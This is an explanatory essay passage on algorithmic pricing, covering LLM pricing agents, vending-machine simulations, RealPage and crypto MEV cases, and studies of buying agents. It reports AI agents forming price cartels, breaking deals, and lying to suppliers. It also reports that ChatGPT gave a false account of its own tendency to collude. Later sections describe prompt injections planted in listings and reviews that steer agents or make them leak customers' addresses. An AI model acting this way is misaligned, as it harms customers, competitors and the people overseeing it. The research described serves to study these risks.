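The notes give some idea of why prices stayed up. The agents' plans in the GPT-4 experiment contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents, and fell by about the same amount when the sentence recommended undercutting instead. Replacing the plan also deleted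 the agent's other notes, which may have contributed, but deletion alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent price cut by a rival was associated with an average cut of about 1 cent in the next round, and roughly half of that response carried over into each later round. At those average rates, a seller making the cut to $1.66 described earlier would gain 7.4 in immediate profit and lose about 2.6 in later profit. The agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than these averages suggest. Still, their caution about price wars probably did more to keep prices high than any punishment they carried out.

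When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutter charged less and earned more. A merchant who noticed this would have reason to change the prompt's wording, so the high prices look less stable than those of the Q-learning programs. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit should weaken the threat of future losses, but it barely changed the average price, which was $1.685 with the instruction and $1.689 without it. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often with the instruction.

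Other simulated markets give mixed results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents decided how much of several goods to sell and ended up dividing the markets among themselves. In Agent Bazaar, sellers undercut one another into bankruptcy. To predict prices, one would need to know a good deal about the market and the agents' instructions, not just that language models set the prices.

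### Cartels among vending machines

Fish and colleagues deliberately kept their agents from communicating, but Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, lets agents email each other in its Vending-Bench Arena. In this simulation, several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to end with the most money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there to fix prices.

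In a later contest, all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then dropped its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent and made its drinks the cheapest on the street. Human cartels break down in much the same way. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes 11 broken agreements to Claude Opus 5, two to GPT-5.6 Sol and one to the Chinese model Kimi K3.

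Collusion rates vary greatly from one version of a model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

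This is encouraging because it suggests that a developer can remove the behaviour. But Opus 5.5 played only four games, all against two opponents that also did not collude, and it still lied to suppliers about what it had paid elsewhere. Nobody has shown that a model that refuses to join a cartel by email would also undercut a rival that never contacts it. It might instead behave like the cautious sellers in Fish's experiment.

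### Why the missing agreement matters in law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of its founding treaty, covers agreements and "concerted practices". Sellers who watch each other and independently arrive at the same high price break neither rule. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

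There is a practical reason for this. A court can order sellers to stop meeting or exchanging price lists, but it cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore its competitors' prices when setting its own. If the court ordered a lower price instead, it would have to work out that price and keep it up to date.

Investigators therefore look for contact between competitors. The vending-machine agents made and accepted offers by email, so a company whose agent had sent those emails would have trouble denying an agreement. The sellers in the experiments of Calvano and Fish exchanged nothing except prices. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such a case might be very hard to prosecute, partly because the firms might not know what strategy their program had learned.

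A merchant who asked a model whether it would lead them to collude could easily get a false answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this, it replied that it would not, although the GPT-4 agents in their experiment had done something very similar to colluding. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That is fair advice to companies, but it doesn't create an offence where there was no agreement.

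### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that does not depend on finding an agreement. An auditor checks whether the seller would have earned more by consistently choosing other prices, given what customers and competitors did at the time. The missed profit is called regret. Let p_t be the price the seller charged in round t, and u_t(p) the profit it would have made in that round at price p. Over T rounds,

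regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, such as "whenever you charged $1.92, charge $1.66", and the auditor uses the rule that would have earned the seller the most. This version is called calibrated regret. If both sellers in Calvano's market always charge $1.92, each has a regret of 7.4 a round, or 22 per cent of its profit. If both always charge $1.47, regret is zero. A seller that forgoes a profitable price cut to avoid a price war has positive regret, because the formula holds competitors' prices fixed.

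The auditor needs the seller's prices and sales, and the probability that the program would choose each price in each round. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it rarely charged. If a program picks $1.66 in one round out of 50, each result at that price counts 50 times. Hartline and colleagues show how to adapt any good pricing algorithm to produce the data the auditor needs, which slightly reduces profit and takes slightly more time. The auditor doesn't need the program's code, an explanation of its reasoning or competitors' records, so the test avoids much of the opacity that makes language models hard to audit.

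Costs are a greater difficulty, because a regulator seldom knows them exactly. The test uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret smallest, which can be too generous. In Calvano's market, $1.92 would be the most profitable response to a competitor's $1.92 if the product cost $1.53 to make. A seller whose true cost was $1 would therefore pass while charging $1.92, the full monopoly price, if the regulator could not rule out a cost of $1.53. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirmed in experiments that a regulator who knew very little about costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level. The same paper relaxed a requirement that a program give every price some chance of selection, which would have forced sellers to try prices they knew to be bad.

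Passing the test also does not prove that the market is competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can approach the monopoly level without either seller threatening the other. This can happen when one seller uses a program with low regret in the ordinary sense, measured against a single fixed price, and a competitor then chooses the most profitable response to it. Calibrated regret is a stricter standard, and the 2025 refinement gives an example where that strictness is needed to exclude programs that promote collusion. A regulator would still be wise to test every large seller in a market.

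Bad pricing also produces regret, so a seller can fail the test without colluding. The two booksellers with the $23 million book, for example, would almost certainly have failed. The test is better suited to deciding which sellers to investigate than to deciding who is guilty.

Language models that set prices are also hard to audit, because they usually output a price without recording the probabilities of the alternatives. An auditor could estimate those probabilities by running the same model on the same input many times, but only if the seller had kept the input and the developer still offered that version of the model. Sellers have little reason to keep the input unless a law requires them to.

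### What the RealPage cases achieved

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose program recommends rents to apartment landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords fed the program confidential data about their rents and that RealPage used the data to advise all of them. *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, in National Mortgage Professional, reports that the allegations also covered features that limited rent decreases, and meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. So the government could point to human contact and a shared pool of data, which Calvano's programs did not involve.

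The parties announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would stop offering software that uses competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and would end the market surveys it used to collect such data, according to ProPublica. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some of the data used to train its models must be at least a year old, and that the program may accept recommended rents automatically only if the user switches this on. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. The terms run for seven years but can end after four if the Justice Department decides they are no longer needed, according to the law firm Reed Smith. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

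*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from another law firm, Taft, called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. That understates the importance of the settlement's restriction on data, which removes what made RealPage's program different from a landlord's own spreadsheet. But the settlement doesn't limit the rents the program recommends, so if programs learned to keep rents high using public listings and old data, they would probably still comply with it.

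In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in the renters' class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The White House's economic advisers estimated in 2024 that rent-pricing software had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. One landlord, LivCor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $7 million to nine states. In September the states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement leaves them with nothing to pursue.

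These defendants settled, so it is unknown how a court would have ruled after a trial. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The ruling shows how much can depend on data sharing, because the software did not pass confidential data from one hotel to another.

### State laws on pricing software

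California and New York have since passed laws that make such cases easier to bring. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing anyone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. The law defines the term as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Under the law, plaintiffs also no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action.

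New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes further. Since December 2025 it has prohibited software that gathers rental data from several owners and recommends rents to them, whether or not the data is confidential. Landlords can be liable if they use such software knowingly or recklessly, even if they never communicated with each other. In November 2025 RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

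Both laws apply only when sellers share a program or a data source. They would not cover two shops that each train a separate program, even if the programs learned to punish every price cut. It is less clear whether they would cover two shops that give the same language model their competitors' prices. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion, and the shops in Fish's experiment only asked for more profit.

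## Trading bots on public blockchains

Trading programs have competed for real money on public blockchains since at least 2017. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that anyone can read. On Ethereum, the blockchain where trading bots have been studied most, the exchanges are often programs, and anyone can trade on them without a licence or giving their name.

### Who decides the order of trades

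A person who wants to trade on Ethereum signs a transaction and broadcasts it to the network. The transaction waits in a public queue until somebody puts it into a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger about every twelve seconds. Transactions in a block run one after another, and whoever assembles the block chooses their order. Until September 2022 that was a "miner", who won the right to add a block by using computing power. Since then "validators", who put up a deposit, have taken turns adding blocks.

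*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. It is now called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### A sandwich trade, step by step

The order of trades matters because many of these exchanges set prices by formula. Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and $200,000. Anyone may trade with it as long as the product of the two amounts stays at 20 million. A user who spends $10,000 brings the dollars to $210,000, so the pool must end with 20,000,000 ÷ 210,000 = 95.24 ETH, and the user gets 4.76 ETH.

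A bot that sees this order waiting can buy first and sell straight afterwards. Without fees, the trades go as follows.

| Step | Dollars in pool | ETH in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 100 | |
| Bot spends $10,000 | 210,000 | 95.24 | 4.76 ETH |
| User spends $10,000 | 220,000 | 90.91 | 4.33 ETH |
| Bot sells its 4.76 ETH | 209,050 | 95.67 | $10,950 |

The bot makes about $950. The user gets 0.43 ETH less, which is also worth about $950 at the pool's prices, so the bot's whole profit comes from the user.

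Users can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If this user refused anything more than 1 per cent below 4.76 ETH, the bot could spend only about $1,030 without making the user's trade fail, and would make about $105. But a tight limit makes trades fail when ordinary trading moves the price.

### The case for the bots

Without the bot's trades, the user's purchase would have left the pool's price at $2,205 per ETH. If ETH still cost $2,000 elsewhere, an arbitrage bot could buy 4.76 ETH there for $9,524, sell it to the pool for $10,000 and keep $476. The pool's price would return to $2,000, so the next buyer would not overpay.

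Daian and colleagues explain that pools of this kind constantly need such trades because the formula takes no account of prices elsewhere. Duschang, in *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*, defends arbitrage on the same grounds and adds that it helps pegged assets, such as a token meant to be worth one dollar, hold their pegs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on MEV, cites a measurement of $132 billion in arbitrage trades with one side on Ethereum and the other elsewhere between September 2022 and October 2023, nearly 30 per cent of all trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges.

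This defence works well for arbitrage but poorly for sandwiches. The sandwich in the example left the pool's price at $2,185, hardly closer to $2,000 than the user's trade alone would have left it, and the user paid an average of $2,310 per ETH instead of $2,100.

### Bidding wars

On 15 November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times its market price, probably by mistake. The first trader to buy the token at the market price and sell it to that person would gain 0.79 ETH, then worth $267. Daian and colleagues watched two bots compete for it. Each attached a fee for the miner to its transaction, then replaced the transaction with a copy offering a higher fee when the other bot outbid it.

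The bots made 85 bids in under fourteen seconds. The winning bid came after 4.9 seconds, at more than five times the opening rate, but cost only $5.13. Bidding continued for almost nine more seconds. If the last bid had won and used as much computation as the winning one, it would have cost about 1 ETH, more than the prize.

Daian and colleagues estimated that riskless trades of this type had brought in at least $6 million in revenue by early 2019. Even in contested auctions, the winners kept most of the revenue on average, so the researchers suspected that the bots were keeping their bids low without any agreement, at the miners' expense. If so, this would be similar to the tacit collusion between Calvano's pricing programs, except that the bots were bidding in auctions rather than setting prices.

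"Flash Boys 2.0" also warned that if the trading profits in past blocks exceed the reward for adding new ones, a miner has reason to rewrite the ledger's recent history and take those profits. Ethereum's present design makes old blocks much harder to rewrite.

### From congestion to private channels

The bidding wars forced ordinary users to offer higher fees to get their transactions into blocks, because replacement bids flooded the network and failed trades took up block space. In 2021 the company Flashbots opened a private channel through which bots could send sealed bids to miners, and most of the bidding left the public queue.

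Users then began to send their trades privately to hide them from sandwich bots. *SoK* quotes an estimate that about 80 per cent of Ethereum's transaction supply now uses private routes. Users have to trust whoever runs the route they choose. Some operators show parts of a waiting trade to arbitrage bots, which bid to trade immediately after it. The operators then pass some of the proceeds back to the user. The details they reveal are sometimes enough for a bot to sandwich the trade.

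Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, measured attacks on supposedly protected trades from July 2023 to June 2026. On Ethereum they found 30,607 sandwiches by seven bots, which kept about $255,000 after fees. On Solana, a blockchain without a public queue, they found 28.0 million sandwiches by 8,631 bots, which kept $345 million, or about $12 a sandwich. Early on, a small group of Solana's validators accounted for a disproportionate share of the attacks. From 2025 the victims clustered around particular trading applications instead, so the trades were probably being leaked from a different source. Two other blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad, had no persistent attackers, although their protections resemble those that failed elsewhere.

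Such totals depend heavily on definitions. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 2,932 sandwiches on private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024, and put the attackers' profits at about $294,000. That is more than Heimbach and colleagues found in three years from the same public ledger, which may be partly because they left out any bot with fewer than 100 sandwiches.

### How a few firms came to assemble the blocks

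Most validators no longer assemble their own blocks. Over 92.5 per cent of blocks in December 2025 came through an auction system called MEV-Boost, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Specialist firms called builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have the validator propose them. An intermediary called a relay passes the best bid to the validator but withholds the block's contents until the validator has signed for it. The system was meant to give small validators the same access to MEV as large ones, so that validating would not become concentrated among a few operators.

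The concentration moved to the builders. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20 per cent of the market, but by September 2024 two of them, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7 per cent. A builder that produces many blocks can offer traders a better chance of having their orders included in the next block, so traders send it their orders, sometimes exclusively. Those orders make its blocks more valuable, so it wins more auctions. Zhang and colleagues identified 75 exclusive streams of orders that supplied 71 per cent of builders' trading-related revenue between September 2023 and August 2025.

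They call the concentration an emergent property of the auction's design, because the market lacks diminishing returns to scale, equal information and easy entry. Their evidence on causes is mostly correlational, and for the two leaders the link between exclusive orders and market share weakened after October 2024. But the builders' subsidies support the general argument. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, found that around September 2025 builders were paying more than the block was worth in at least 70 per cent of cases, which makes sense only if a larger market share brings in money later.

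One attempt to decentralise the market seems to have backfired. Beaverbuild gave up its own operation and joined BuilderNet, a group of builders that share their orders for this purpose, but several of Beaverbuild's most valuable suppliers moved to Titan. In mid-2026, Rated's *PBS Landscape* showed Titan with 50.6 per cent of roughly a day's blocks, BuilderNet with 29.9 and a newcomer called Quasar with 15.5. The sum of the squared shares, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is about 3,700, and US guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

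Titan's share of blocks probably understates its position. Rosenmayr and Samadi estimate that builders have retained $404 million and paid validators $1.36 billion since the start of 2024, and that Titan now takes 80 to 85 per cent of what builders retain. Builders later refund part of the retained money to traders, so these sums are not profits. Rosenmayr and Samadi's firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company, but they used public data that others can check.

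A trade on 12 March 2026 shows how much a builder can collect. A user of the lending service Aave tried to swap $50 million for Aave's own token, but the order ended up in a pool that held about $74,000, and the user received tokens worth about $36,000. Rekt's anonymous article *Price Impact Kills* reports that a bot then took 17,929 ETH out of the distorted pool and paid 13,087 of it, about $30 million, to the builder Titan for the place right after the user's trade in the block. Titan paid the validator 568 ETH. A builder has to outbid only the second-best block, and no rival could match a block that contained this trade.

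### The trap of April 2023

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in twelve seconds by exploiting the predictable behaviour of sandwich bots. Michael Eisen's friends had wondered how to exploit a bookseller's predictable prices in a similar way.

The brothers ran validators. When one of them was due to propose a block, they sent out orders to buy thinly traded tokens. Sandwich bots responded as usual, with orders to buy the tokens first and sell them immediately after the brothers' purchase. The bots' owners relied on the relay to keep this sequence hidden until the validator had committed to it. But a bug in the relay's software made it release the block's contents in exchange for a signature on an invalid block header, the summary that a validator signs. The brothers then built a different block in which the bots still bought, but the brothers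 sold tokens they already held. This left the bots with tokens that hardly anyone wanted.

An Ethereum validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses some of its deposit as a penalty. The deposit was 32 ETH, roughly $58,000 at the time, so even losing all of it would have been a negligible cost.

Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, would build the auction into the network's rules, so validators and builders would no longer have to trust a relay. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* reports that the upgrade is due on a test network on 15 December 2026 and has no date for the main network. The upgrade would close the gap the brothers used, but large builders would keep their advantages.

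### Fraud without a false statement

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and several conspiracies. After a trial of several weeks, the jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* reports that the jurors told the judge in a note that some had cried and many had not slept.

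Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. The government probably cannot appeal, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that the rule against trying someone twice applies when a judge acquits a defendant after the jury deadlocks.

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence its recipient. According to DL News, prosecutors cited the switch from buying to selling and the invalid signature as misrepresentations. The defence replied that the lure orders carried no promise about their position in the block. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that the false fields in the signed header had no effect on the relay's behaviour, because the bug would have caused it to release the block anyway.

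Prosecutors also argued that the brothers had not behaved as an "honest validator" is expected to. Coin Center (2025), which campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, objected that aggressive competition between validators is normal and that nobody had fair notice of such a standard. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, called the prosecution an attempt to impose new rules retroactively. Clarke similarly described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", as quoted in Toon's *Code is Law* (2026).

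She compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 inflated the price of a token and borrowed against it on the platform Mango Markets. A judge overturned his fraud conviction in 2025, partly because the platform had no rules against manipulation and did not formally require borrowers to repay (Venable, *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, 2025).

Conduct that a blockchain's code permits may still be illegal. Clarke ruled only on whether the evidence supported the charges, and said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or had broken other laws. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Navinder Sarao's orders in the E-mini market misled other programs in much the same way as the brothers'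 lures did, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud as well as spoofing. But he traded on a regulated exchange, and Congress banned spoofing there by name in 2010. Congress could pass a similar rule for blockchains.

Until it does, the ruling probably helps the bots' owners too. A sandwich bot makes no statement to the user whose price it worsens, so a fraud charge against its owner would face the same difficulty.

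### A public ledger with private parts

Anyone can read every settled trade on Ethereum for free, in exact order. The Consolidated Audit Trail records the sequence of trades less reliably, but it includes cancelled orders and customer codes, which Ethereum's ledger lacks.

Most of the 85 bids for the Free Coin trade never reached the ledger. Daian and colleagues had to run six computers around the world for nine months to record these messages as they passed. The sealed bids that replaced public bidding are visible only to the firms that receive them. Exclusive deals are also private, so Rosenmayr and Samadi had to infer them. For example, if Titan builds half of all blocks but receives over 75 per cent of a trader's fees, Titan and the trader probably have an arrangement.

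The ledger identifies traders only by address. Zhang and colleagues note that one trader may use hundreds of addresses, which also makes it hard to rule out wash trading in agents' payments. Daian and colleagues found people who had traced their lost money to a bot's address but could only post a public comment there. One asked for the money back to pay for a semester's education.

Intent is even harder to establish. A bot that buys and sells all day will sometimes, by chance, have a stranger's trade fall between two of its own. Heimbach and colleagues therefore counted a bot as an attacker only if sandwiches made up at least a quarter of its trades. That threshold is sensible for statistics, but it would not prove much in court about any single trade.

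Even the $50 million Aave trade, which was conspicuous and fully public once settled, produced contradictory accounts. ForkLog's *Investor Loses $50 Million in Token Swap on Aave* described a classic sandwich attack in which the bot first bought the token on another exchange, Bancor. Rekt replied that nobody had touched the pool in that block before the user's trade arrived. Rekt's account is more convincing, because buying on Bancor does not change the price in a different pool, and the pool's formula alone explains the loss. The formula gives the user about 331 tokens before fees, and the user received 327. But CoW Protocol, the service that routed the order, also found signs that the order had leaked from a private channel into the public queue. The ledger cannot show whether it did, because it does not record who saw a trade before it ran.

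## Magentic Marketplace: manipulation of buying agents in a simulated market

The Peraire-Bueno brothers used orders to lure the bots they exploited, because those bots reacted to orders. A buying agent that runs on a language model also reads product descriptions and sellers' messages, where a dishonest seller can write almost anything. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, tested the effects of such manipulation in a simulated market where 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses.

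### From search to payment

The market had two versions, one with Mexican restaurants and one with contractors. Each customer wanted one to three particular items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, which returned businesses' names and descriptions, and could then message the businesses to ask about prices and extras. The businesses' agents replied with text or priced offers, and the customer's agent finished by paying for an offer.

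The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase included everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, an agent that paid $18 at a suitable restaurant gained its customer $40 − $18 = $22. If the restaurant lacked outdoor seating that the customer had asked for, the customer lost $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

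When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With ordinary text search, the leading models did worse but still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes.

### Five ways to mislead a buying agent

In the manipulation tests, a dishonest business put misleading text in its description, and the researchers measured the average number of payments it received, out of a possible three.

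The first text claimed awards and certifications that the business did not have, and the second invented thousands of happy customers and a top rating. Both brought in extra payments, most clearly from two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The third warned of dangers such as food poisoning at rival businesses, but Bansal and colleagues report no particular success for it.

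The other two were prompt injections. The weaker one was written as a system instruction to choose the attacker's business. The stronger one described a fake emergency and told agents to avoid named competitors. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent the attacker every payment. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted, but in the restaurant market the stronger injection cut Gemini's average number of payments to honest businesses to 1.6 out of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases for its results to mean much. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the study, omits the "often" when describing the vulnerable models and attributes full resistance to the older Sonnet 4, although its chart shows Sonnet 4.5.

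In other experiments, claims of authority and popularity also worked better than fear. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that moderately worded claims of authority swayed 73.3 per cent of product recommendations, claims of popularity 50.7 per cent, and appeals to loss aversion 9.6 per cent. Claims of authority had the same effect as a price cut of about 15 per cent, and appeals to loss aversion the same effect as a cut of less than 1 per cent.

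Counting payments also hides differences in strength between tactics that nearly always work. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, attached a promotional sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. With each of six types of sentence, agents chose the promoted product at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price rise needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. For $100 headphones, the strongest sentence was therefore worth about $21 to the seller. Most of the models tested, including the reference model, GPT-4o, were old by 2026.

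### More search results, worse purchases

Consumer welfare fell when Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, even though one attraction of buying agents is that they could compare far more options than a person would. In the restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its usual settings.

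These percentages overstate how often the agents' purchases went wrong. A suitable purchase at the average price adds that price to welfare and an unsuitable one subtracts it, so replacing a suitable purchase with an unsuitable one lowers welfare by twice the price. If all of GPT-5's purchases had been suitable at first, replacing 22 per cent of them with unsuitable ones would have been enough to produce its fall in welfare.

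Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its welfare still fell by about a fifth, according to Microsoft. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists draw agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, which add irrelevant text for the model to process and make the first offers to arrive more likely to be poor. The first part of this explanation fits the findings of *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), in which models' accuracy fell across a range of tasks as the number of options grew to as many as 640. Prompting a small Llama model to reason step by step or criticise its own answer did not stop the decline.

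### The first offer usually wins

Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions, so even the model that resisted deception did not wait to compare prices. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where the first offer won 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. Position in the search results had much less effect on the leading models, which chose about equally among three identical businesses.

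This preference for the first offer changes what a business should spend money on. Suppose a restaurant sells a meal for $20 that costs $12 to make, and buyers accept the first of three offers 90 per cent of the time and the last 5 per cent of the time. The restaurant earns an average of $7.20 per enquiry if it replies first and 40 cents if it replies last. If the slowest restaurant spent another dollar on better ingredients, its earnings would drop to 35 cents per enquiry, because few buyers would consider its offer. Software that moved it from last to first would be worth $6.80 per enquiry. A marketplace could remove most of this reward for speed by holding all the offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

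The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may be based on only 15 purchases, three in each of five runs. Customers also lose nothing when an agent accepts the first offer if the later ones are no better. The test shows that agents don't wait for other offers, but it doesn't measure how much customers lose as a result.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on hotel bookings where all the options appeared together. Five small or weak models took the first hotel listed 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, but their preferences differed widely. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393. So most models can compare options shown together, but the test could not show whether they would wait for an option that had yet to arrive.

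### Newer models in shops that favour certain products

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Magentic tests on the models of late 2026. The closest study is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the Magentic work. *CAVEAT* tested agents on nine simulated shopping sites, using requests that exactly one product satisfied best. Each site had a neutral version and a version that promoted other products through sponsored slots, biased rankings, late-appearing fees and similar commercial methods. Neither version gave false facts about products or contained injected instructions. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3 per cent of the time on the promotional ones.

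Newer models did better. In the general shop with promotion switched on and little reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-5 stayed at or near zero, while GPT-5.5 reached 11.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51.7 per cent. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90 per cent.

That success did not carry over to a catalogue of 2,112 products. With the same high level of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 90 per cent of the time when the shop was neutral, and never in 50 attempts when it was not. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something that met the customer's basic requirements, which the strict scoring still counted as a failure. The result in the neutral shop suggests that a long list alone no longer prevents the strongest models from finding the best product, but they still stop early and can miss it when the shop decides what comes first.

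The researchers largely corrected this by having the agent write down the customer's wishes before browsing and giving it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough. Its success rate in the large catalogue rose from zero to 80 per cent. Putting the same advice in ordinary instructions raised it only to 13.3 per cent.

### Instructions hidden in reviews and listings

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted two fixed injections, but a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until something works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which the security company Gray Swan AI invited people to do this. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in settings such as coding and computer use. They succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent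 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker could expect one success in about 200 attempts, which takes little effort if a program writes them.

Attacks in a simulated online shop succeeded far more often than those in the competition. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could put them, and their attacks succeeded in 42 to 69 per cent of runs with agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the gap is probably due to counting, because they used a small set of attacks refined in pilot runs, while the competition counted every attempt, including weak ones.

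Attacks aimed at the customer succeeded in about half of the runs and usually did not affect the requested purchase. A customer could receive the right product and never learn that the agent had given away their home address. The disclosure would not appear in order records either. An investigator would need the text that the agent read at the time, which the attacker may since have deleted.

The signature on a payment record proves that a shopping agent authorised the purchase, but not that the customer's wishes determined the choice. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers placed instructions in product descriptions to change which product an agent ranked first under Google's payment protocol, without having to break or forge any signature.

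### Sellers that adapt

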